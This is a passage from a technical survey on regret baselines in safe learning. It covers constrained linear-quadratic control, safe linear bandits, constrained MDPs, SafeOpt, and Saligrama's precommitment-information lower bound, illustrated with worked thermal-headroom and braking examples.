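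They require both the learner and the baseline to satisfy each limit with probability at least $1-\delta$ at every step. The noise is Gaussian, so under a fixed linear controller the state is also Gaussian, and a chance constraint becomes a limit on its variance. As in the heating example, allowing a 5% chance of violation means the limit must be at least 1.64 standard deviations from the average state. In many dimensions, the corresponding condition is linear in the covariance matrix, so standard convex optimisation can find the best safe linear controller.

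The learning algorithm first finds the covariance that would give the lowest penalty if the system were as favourable as the data allow. It then mixes it with the covariance of a known safe policy until the mixture is safe despite the remaining uncertainty.

Under a chance constraint, unbounded noise no longer reduces the linear class to one controller. In the one-dimensional example, the state has a standard deviation of 1.08 under the unconstrained optimum, which therefore meets a 5% chance constraint for any upper limit above about 1.78. If the upper limit is 1.7, the best linear controller has $K\approx0.747$ and an average penalty of 1.66, much closer to 1.618 than to 2. But these controllers still act symmetrically, and the protection is different because a 5% chance of violation at each step allows about 50 violations in 1,000 steps.

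### Why the rates are not comparable

| Paper | Baseline | Constraint | Dimensions | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Best safe linear controller | Hard limits, bounded noise | Many | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Schiffer and Janson, 2024 | Best controller in a general class | Limits on the expected state | One | $T^{2/3}$, or $\sqrt T$ with large noise |
| Schiffer and Janson, 2025 | Best truncated linear controller | Limits on the expected state | One | $\sqrt T$ |
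| Hutchinson and colleagues | Best stable linear controller | Chance constraints, Gaussian noise | Many | $\sqrt T$ |

The rates in the last column go from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt T$, but they aren't all directly comparable. The 2025 result improves on the linear results in one dimension, with both a better rate and a stronger baseline. Hutchinson and colleagues don't improve on Li and colleagues in the same sense, because their $\sqrt T$ bound holds under chance constraints and doesn't establish that rate under hard limits.

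Even under identical constraints, a better rate can accompany worse performance. If baselines $A$ and $B$ have average penalties $J_A$ and $J_B$, then

$$\text{regret against }B=\text{regret against }A+T(J_A-J_B).$$

Suppose one learner has regret of exactly $\sqrt T$ against the safe linear controller in the example, and another has regret of exactly $T^{2/3}$ against the truncated controller. After a million steps, the first has a total penalty of 2,001,000 and the second about 1,649,000, which is 18% lower despite the worse regret rate. The first learner doesn't catch up over a longer run, because its baseline's penalty is higher by about 0.36 per step.

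A regret bound is also only an upper limit. Regret of −3,500 and regret slightly above zero both satisfy a $\sqrt T$ bound, so we can't tell from the theorem whether a learner matches a weak baseline or easily beats it.

The rate also leaves out factors that don't depend on $T$. The bound from Li and colleagues includes a factor that grows quickly with the number of state variables and actions. With ten of each, that factor alone exceeds 200,000, so the bound is uninformative for runs of realistic length. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but comparing $T^{2/3}$ with $\sqrt T$ wouldn't show this.

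None of these rates measures the gap between the baseline and the best safe policy. Schiffer and Janson leave open whether a learner can achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$, or even $T^{2/3}$, against the best of all safe controllers, and for some other systems such regret must grow linearly. Two baselines that are easy to compute can still bound the gap. The best safe policy can't have a lower penalty than the unconstrained optimum or a higher one than a safe truncated controller. In the example with limits of ±0.6, its average penalty is therefore between 1.618 and 1.639, so the truncated controller is at most 1.3% worse than the best safe policy. If the safe linear controller were used instead of the truncated one, the upper bound would be 2.

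## Learning what is safe when the oracle may be out of reach

Learners in the constrained linear-quadratic problem can approach their baselines because safe operation keeps producing data about the dynamics. In other systems, safe operation may not produce the data a learner needs. If the only way to find out whether a machine tolerates full power is to run it at full power, a learner that must stay safe may never find out. No safe learner can then match an oracle that is given the machine's limits, and researchers have to decide whether to keep that oracle as the baseline.

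### Bandits with a safety limit

The simplest setting for studying this is a *bandit* problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and observes a noisy reward or loss, but the actions don't change any underlying state. In a linear bandit, each action is a vector $x$ with expected loss $\mu^\top x$, and the learner doesn't know $\mu$. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, added a limit that every action must meet:

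$$\mu^\top Bx\le c,$$

where the learner knows $B$ and $c$. An electricity supplier might face such a problem if it had to manage demand at low cost without overloading the grid. Amani and colleagues measure regret over $T$ rounds against the best safe action, $x^*$, so their baseline is the full-knowledge safe oracle.

Their algorithm starts by taking random actions from a small set that is safe whatever the value of $\mu$. It uses the results to compute a confidence set, which contains the true $\mu$ with high probability. From then on, it considers only actions that are safe for every $\mu$ in the confidence set and picks the one with the lowest loss under the most favourable of those values.

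The regret bound depends on the best safe action's slack, $\Delta=c-\mu^\top Bx^*$. If $\Delta$ is positive and the learner knows it, exploring for on the order of $\log T/\Delta^2$ rounds is enough to establish that $x^*$ is safe. The learner's regret is then of order $\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors, like that of an ordinary bandit algorithm.

If $x^*$ lies exactly on the limit, the learner can never be sure that $x^*$ is safe. It has to keep a margin proportional to its estimation error, so it faces the same trade-off between exploration and lost performance as in the linear-quadratic problem, and its regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. Amani and colleagues call the extra loss the "regret of safety" and leave open whether another algorithm could improve on $T^{2/3}$.

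The faster rate applies only when the limit doesn't affect the oracle. Suppose $x^*$ has some slack and a better action exists that breaks the limit. Because the set of actions is convex, a short enough step from $x^*$ towards the better action would stay within the limit and lower the loss, so $x^*$ wouldn't be the best safe action. So if $\Delta$ is positive, $x^*$ must also be the best action without the limit. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* makes a related assumption in its analysis of reinforcement learning, that the best safe policy lies strictly inside the safety budget, though possibly very close to its edge.

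### The same rate against a lower baseline

*Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) presents Safe-LTS, an algorithm that achieves regret of order $\sqrt T$ even when the best safe action lies on the safety limit. Standard Thompson sampling picks a random value of the unknown reward parameter, centred on the current estimate, and chooses the action that would be best if that value were true. Safe-LTS chooses only among actions that it can certify as safe, and it makes the random variation larger so that the learner still explores enough with fewer actions to choose from.

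This is the same order of regret as for ordinary Thompson sampling without a safety limit, but regret there is measured against the best action overall, while for Safe-LTS it is measured against the best safe action. The matching rates therefore don't show that safety has almost no effect on performance. They do partly reflect a real achievement, since Safe-LTS finds the boundary of the safe set quickly enough to keep the same order of regret. It receives a noisy measurement of the constraint after every action, which the learner in the 2019 bandit problem did not.

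One of the test problems shows how different these baselines can be. The expected reward is $0.9x_1+0.23x_2$, and the limit is $0.55x_1+0.31x_2\le0.11$. If both components can range from −1 to 1, the best action overall is $(1,1)$, with a reward of 1.13. The best safe action is about $(0.76,-1)$, with a reward of 0.457. The limit lowers the best possible reward by 60%, or about 6,700 over 10,000 rounds. The regret of Safe-LTS doesn't include this loss, but it would grow in proportion to $T$ if it were measured against the unconstrained optimum.

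The order of regret also leaves out a constant that grows as the safety limit $C$ gets tighter. Safe-LTS multiplies its random variation by $1+2LS/C$, where $L$ bounds the size of an action and $S$ bounds the size of the unknown parameters. In the test problem this factor is at least 25.

To isolate the loss from not knowing which actions are safe, Moradipari and colleagues also compared Safe-LTS with ordinary Thompson sampling that was given the safe set. Average regret over 20 random problems grew at a similar rate for both algorithms, which supports the researchers' claim about learning.

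A safety rule that sets a minimum level of reward doesn't change the baseline. In *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Khezeli and Bitar (2020) give the example of a clinical trial in which no patient's expected response may fall far below that of a known treatment. The best treatment automatically meets this requirement, so the safe oracle and the unconstrained optimum are the same. Their algorithm mixes the known treatment with experimental ones, and its regret is at most of order $\sqrt T\log T$. This is close to the rate for ordinary bandits, which here does mean that the safety rule has little effect on long-run performance.

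Researchers can also measure how much longer learning takes when the learner must stay safe. Shang, Barlier and colleagues (2023), in *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification*, count the trials a learner needs to identify the best safe action, for example when a telecommunications company tests power settings while maintaining a minimum quality of service. Their bound on this number includes extra trials for an initial phase of cautious exploration. This measure suits a company that cares about the final setting and not about performance during the test, but it leaves out any loss from using the best safe setting instead of the best setting overall.

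### Trading regret against violations

Three 2026 papers on constrained decision processes use the best safe policy as the baseline but differ in how much the learner may violate the constraint. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) requires the constraint to hold in expectation in every episode, and its algorithm, MA-OPS, needs a safe policy to start from. FlexDOME, from *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026), and SVAE, from *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026), do not need a safe starting policy but allow some violations. Both papers total the violations without letting cautious periods offset dangerous ones.

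| Algorithm | Where the limit applies | Known safe policy | Order of regret | Order of total violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-OPS | Each episode, on average | Required | $\sqrt T$ | None, with high probability |
| FlexDOME | Each episode, on average | Not required | $T^{5/6}$ | Nearly constant |
| SVAE | Each step | Not required | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |

FlexDOME starts with tightened constraints and gradually reduces the margin. Earlier methods for the same problem have regret and violations of order $\sqrt T$. Ignoring constants, after a million episodes FlexDOME's bound on regret is 100 times higher than theirs, but its bound on violations has barely grown, while theirs has reached 1,000. A reader who saw only the regret would rank FlexDOME last, even though the extra regret may result from keeping violations much lower.

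For MA-OPS, the value of the initial safe policy depends on its safety margin $d$, the distance between its expected violation cost and the limit. The learner can occasionally try an uncertain policy as long as it follows the safe one often enough to keep the average within the limit. A small margin allows few such trials. If $\rho$ is the largest margin that any policy achieves, the regret is of order

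$$\frac{\sqrt T}{\rho}+\frac{1}{d\rho},$$

and Zuo and Stradi prove that no algorithm with the same safety guarantee can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. With $d=0.01$ and $\rho=0.1$, the second term is 1,000. It doesn't grow with $T$, so a poor starting policy delays learning but doesn't prevent it.

### Competing with what the learner can reach

Safe exploration can also stop permanently. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced in 2015, allows for this by using the best setting it can safely reach, called the *reachable optimum*, as its baseline. The algorithm tunes a setting whose performance must never fall below a threshold, starting from a setting known to be safe. It assumes that performance can't change faster than a certain rate between neighbouring settings, so good performance at one setting guarantees acceptable performance nearby. Testing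 these neighbours can certify more settings as safe, and the algorithm repeats this until it can't safely go further.

Suppose a machine has ten settings with the following performance, and performance must not fall below 2.

| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The learner starts at setting 2 and is given that performance changes by at most 2 between neighbouring settings. For simplicity, its measurements have no error. A performance of 5 at setting 2 guarantees at least 3 at settings 1 and 3, so the learner can test both. Setting 3 performs at 6, which guarantees at least 4 at setting 4 and at least 2 at setting 5. But setting 5 performs at only 3, so setting 6 could be as low as 1. The learner can't test setting 6, and it has no evidence that the settings beyond it are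 safe.

The reachable optimum is therefore 6, at setting 3. The full-knowledge safe oracle uses setting 10, which is also the unconstrained optimum, and gets 9. The safety threshold would make no difference to someone who already knew the machine, but it prevents the learner from ever finding setting 10. A learner that finds setting 3 is 33% below the oracle but has no loss against the reachable optimum, because that baseline excludes the higher peak.

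This makes sense for judging the search, since no learner with the same assumptions and the same guarantee could have crossed the gap. But more cautious assumptions lower the baseline. If the designer assumes that performance could change by 4 between neighbours, the learner can't certify anything beyond setting 2. The reachable optimum drops to 5, and a learner that never moves has zero loss, although its performance is 44% below the safe oracle's.

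Amani and colleagues note that SafeOpt has convergence guarantees but no bounds on cumulative regret. Even a learner that eventually finds the reachable optimum may lose a lot of performance on the way.

### Evidence before commitment

Saligrama keeps the full-knowledge safe oracle as the baseline and asks when a safe learner can approach it. The learner must be *uniformly safe*, meaning that under every model considered possible at the start, the probability of any violation during the whole run is at most $\eta$. The learner can act more boldly once the data favour a less dangerous model, but the guarantee must also cover the chance that the data are misleading.

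Suppose the true model is $\theta$, and a more dangerous model $\theta'$ is still possible. Saligrama defines *commitment* as the first action after which the learner can no longer stay safe under $\theta'$, whatever it does next. A uniformly safe learner may therefore commit with probability at most $\eta$ under $\theta'$, and it needs strong evidence against $\theta'$ before it commits, because the committing action produces its own measurement only after it has been taken.

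The useful evidence is therefore what the learner can collect before it commits. Let $P_\theta$ and $P_{\theta'}$ be the distributions of the learner's record under the two models, with the record stopped just before the committing action produces its measurement. The *precommitment information* is the largest value that any uniformly safe policy can achieve for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

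$$I=\sup_\pi\ \mathbb E_\theta\!\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(\text{record})}{P_{\theta'}(\text{record})}\right].$$

It is the expected logarithm of the odds in favour of the true model, measured in nats. Each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

### A device with limited thermal headroom

In Saligrama's main example, a device receives a command $u_t$ between 0 and 1 in each round and earns a reward of $u_t$. Heat uses up a safety margin $d_t$, the thermal headroom, which must never become negative:

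$$d_{t+1}=d_t-\theta u_t^2 .$$

The learner can't observe the headroom. After each command it observes only $y_t=\theta u_t+\xi_t$, where $\xi_t$ is normally distributed noise. The device is either healthy, with $\theta=0$, or worn. The example uses 10,000 rounds, an initial headroom of 1, a wear parameter of 0.04 and noise with a standard deviation of 1.

On a healthy device, commands use no headroom. The safe oracle knows this, gives the maximum command in every round and earns 10,000.

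On a worn device, the squared commands may add up to at most $1/0.04=25$. Equal commands give the most reward within this limit, because the reward is proportional to the command but the wear is proportional to its square. Each command is then $\sqrt{25/10{,}000}=0.05$, for a total reward of 500. The same policy is safe and earns 500 on a healthy device too, so the max-min baseline is 500.

To earn much more on a healthy device, the learner must exceed the budget of 25, which is the point of commitment. Before then, each command provides $0.04^2u_t^2/2=0.0008u_t^2$ nats. The squared commands add up to at most 25, so the total is at most

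$$0.0008\times25=0.02\text{ nats}.$$

Using the budget faster or slower doesn't change this total, because evidence and wear both depend on the squared command. For example, if the learner gave 25 full commands, the average reading would differ by 0.04 between a healthy and a worn device, but noise would give that average a standard deviation of 0.2.

Saligrama sets the permitted risk at $\eta=1/T^2$, which is one in 100 million here. To commit reliably on healthy devices but this rarely on worn ones, a learner needs about $\log(1/\eta)=18.4$ nats of evidence, or odds of 100 million to one. Only 0.02 nats are available, which correspond to odds of about 1.02 to one.

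### Why no safe policy can do much better

The lower bound turns this shortage of evidence into lost reward. Let $p$ be the probability that a policy never commits on a healthy device, and $q$ the same probability on a worn one. Uniform safety requires $q\ge1-\eta$. The learner decides whether to commit using only its record, so the two probabilities can't differ more than the records allow:

$$p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\le I .$$

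This is an application of the *data-processing inequality*, which states that summarising data, here as "committed" or "did not commit", can't make two models easier to tell apart. With $I=0.02$ and $\eta=10^{-8}$, $p$ must be at least 0.998, so a safe learner commits on fewer than 1 in 500 healthy devices.

A run without commitment earns at most 500, and no run earns more than 10,000. The learner's expected reward on a healthy device is therefore at most

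$$0.9982\times500+0.0018\times10{,}000\approx517 .$$

Every uniformly safe policy must lose at least 9,483 against the oracle. Saligrama also gives a simpler formula,

$$\text{regret}\ \ge\ G\left(\tfrac12e^{-I}-\eta\right)-T\eta ,$$

where $G$ is the 9,500 available only through commitment. It is easier to apply but much looser, since it guarantees a loss of only 4,656 in this example.

Now suppose an engineer builds a safe controller that earns 490 on a healthy device.

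| Baseline | Reward | Loss of the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Full-knowledge safe oracle | 10,000 | 95% |
| Upper bound for any uniformly safe learner | 517 | 5% |
| Max-min baseline | 500 | 2% |

On a worn device, the oracle could earn only 500, so a controller earning 490 would lose 2% against both the oracle and the max-min baseline. The 95% loss arises only because the device happens to be healthy.

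The extremely low permitted risk is only part of the explanation. Even if the engineer accepted a 1% chance of damaging a worn device, a safe learner could commit on at most about 3.6% of healthy devices, and its expected reward on healthy devices would be at most about 840.

The sensor is also too noisy for a run of this length. Even 10,000 full commands would provide only 8 nats, so the noise might explain the loss without the safety rule. It could not explain the loss over a million rounds, because full commands would provide 800 nats, far more than the 27.6 needed. A safe learner could still collect only 0.02 before committing. The max-min baseline would be 5,000 and the oracle's reward a million, so the loss would rise to 99.5%.

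Regret that grows more slowly than $T$ can also hide a large unavoidable loss. Suppose a healthy device does wear, with a parameter of 0.01 instead of zero. The oracle then earns 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, while the max-min policy earns 500. Over a million rounds they earn 10,000 and 5,000. Average regret per round falls from 0.05 to 0.005, which looks like successful learning, but the max-min policy earns only half the oracle's reward in both cases. A learner could hardly do better, because it has even less evidence to tell the devices apart. Saligrama therefore compares regret with the size of the oracle's advantage as well as with $T$.

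The same obstacle can occur in linear systems with quadratic penalties. Saligrama describes a controller with two inputs, one of which uses up a hidden safety margin. The controller observes the state perfectly, but the state doesn't reveal which input is dangerous. Every uniformly safe policy then has regret that grows linearly in $T$. This is compatible with the previous section's $\sqrt T$ results for linear-quadratic problems, which hold when safe operation keeps revealing the unknown dynamics.

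Zuo and Stradi use a similar argument for the $1/(d\rho)$ term in their lower bound. They also stop the learner's record when the learner first chooses a policy that would be unsafe under one of two possible models. But their learner can gain a little information in every episode without using anything up, so it eventually gathers enough. Here, the device's headroom never recovers, so once the learner has used the worn device's budget, it can't safely experiment again.

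### Changing the sensor

Changing the learning algorithm can't help much when precommitment information is this limited, but changing the sensor can. Saligrama considers a sensor that measures the remaining headroom directly, $y_t=d_t+\xi_t$. With this sensor, past commands leave a lasting difference between healthy and worn devices, which the learner can measure repeatedly without using more headroom.

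Suppose the learner follows the max-min policy and gives a command of 0.05 in every round. After $t$ rounds, a worn device has lost $0.0001t$ of headroom and a healthy one has lost none. With the same noise as before, the evidence adds up to about $(0.0001)^2t^3/6$ nats, which reaches 18.4 after about 2,200 rounds. The learner can then switch to full commands and earn about 7,900 in total on a typical healthy device. On a worn device, it would almost always keep giving commands of 0.05 and earn 500.

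With either sensor, the oracle earns 10,000 and the max-min baseline earns 500. A controller that earned 490 would be close to the best possible with the original sensor, but with this one it could earn much more. Its loss against the max-min baseline is 2% in both cases, so that measure doesn't distinguish them.

In some systems, a learner can make partial progress. Saligrama simulates a machine with eight components, one of them faulty. The learner can safely inspect one component at a time for 36 rounds, and must then protect every component it hasn't ruled out. Protecting more components lowers output. After the inspections, an average of 3.6 components remained suspect. The learner's average reward per round was 0.39, which is 2.5 times the 0.16 earned by a controller that always protected all eight components, but 61% less than the oracle's reward of 1.

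### Braking: when caution is informative

The oracle is a more realistic target if the learner can find out what it needs to know by acting safely. In Saligrama's braking example, a vehicle repeatedly approaches a wall from a distance $D$, and its reward is its initial speed. A vehicle with braking strength $\theta$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2\theta)$ to stop from speed $v$, so the highest safe speed is $\sqrt{2D\theta}$. The learner initially knows only that $\theta$ is between 0.5 and 1.5, but it gets a noisy measurement of $\theta$ every time it brakes.

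With $D=1$ and a true braking strength of 1, the oracle drives at 1.41. A controller that always assumes the weakest brakes drives at 1, which is 29% slower. The learner can start at that speed and measure its braking strength at every stop. It can do this as well at low speed as at high speed, so it never has to risk a crash to find out whether it could go faster.

The learner does have to allow for error in its estimate of $\theta$. If it treated its best estimate as exact, it would overestimate the brakes half the time, and crash each time. More data would make the overestimates smaller without making them less frequent. After ten measurements, such a learner would have an 82% chance of having crashed at least once.

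Saligrama's learner uses the lower end of a confidence interval instead, which keeps the probability of any crash over 5,000 episodes below one in 25 million. With measurement noise of 0.3, it would typically drive about 10% slower than the oracle after 100 episodes and 1.4% slower after 5,000. Its total regret is of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$, so the average loss per episode approaches zero. Against the max-min baseline, it would show a gain of about 39% after 5,000 episodes.

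### Whether an unavoidable gap is a cost

One could call the oracle's 10,000 an unfair standard in the headroom example. No uniformly safe learner can average more than 517 on a healthy device, so a 95% loss is almost no evidence of the controller's quality. Raising the controller's reward from 490 to 500 would remove all of its loss against the max-min baseline but reduce its loss against the oracle by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the comparison with the oracle would be of little use to an engineer choosing between safe algorithms.

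The owner of the device, however, still loses the 9,500. Suppose 90% of devices are healthy. A perfect test before the first round would raise the average reward from 500 to 9,050, so it would be worth up to 8,550 per device. The owner could also look for a better sensor or more headroom. If the engineer reported only the 2% loss against the max-min baseline, the owner would have no reason to consider any of these options.

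The max-min baseline can also make excessive caution look harmless. If the engineer guarded against a wear parameter of 0.16 instead of 0.04, the max-min reward would fall from 500 to 250. A controller earning 245 would still fall only 2% short of it, although it would earn half as much as before. The oracle's reward on a healthy device would stay at 10,000, so a comparison with the oracle would at least show the decline.

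It is less clear that the gap should be called a cost of safety, since the limit doesn't restrict the oracle at all on a healthy device. In the split from the first section, the constraint itself accounts for none of the loss, and missing knowledge accounts for the 9,500 between the oracle and the max-min baseline. But the safety rule and the missing knowledge cause that loss together, as they did for the robot that couldn't tell a wet road from a dry one.

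The gap also reflects how strict the guarantee is. Uniform safety requires the same protection against a worn device whether one device in two is worn or one in a million. Saligrama notes that the lower bound doesn't cover rules that limit total violations instead of the probability of any violation, and that earlier work on safe linear bandits achieved near-optimal learning under such a rule. Some of the loss may therefore come from requiring near-certain protection in every run.

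Calling a gap unavoidable requires a proof, and Saligrama's theorem provides one only when precommitment information is limited. Plentiful information doesn't guarantee that a learner can reach the oracle, because the learner may need different experiments to rule out different dangers, or may be unable to move safely to the better way of operating. Saligrama leaves open the general case in which information keeps growing, but more slowly than in proportion to time. A large gap in such a system could come from the safety requirement or a poor algorithm, and regret alone wouldn't show which.
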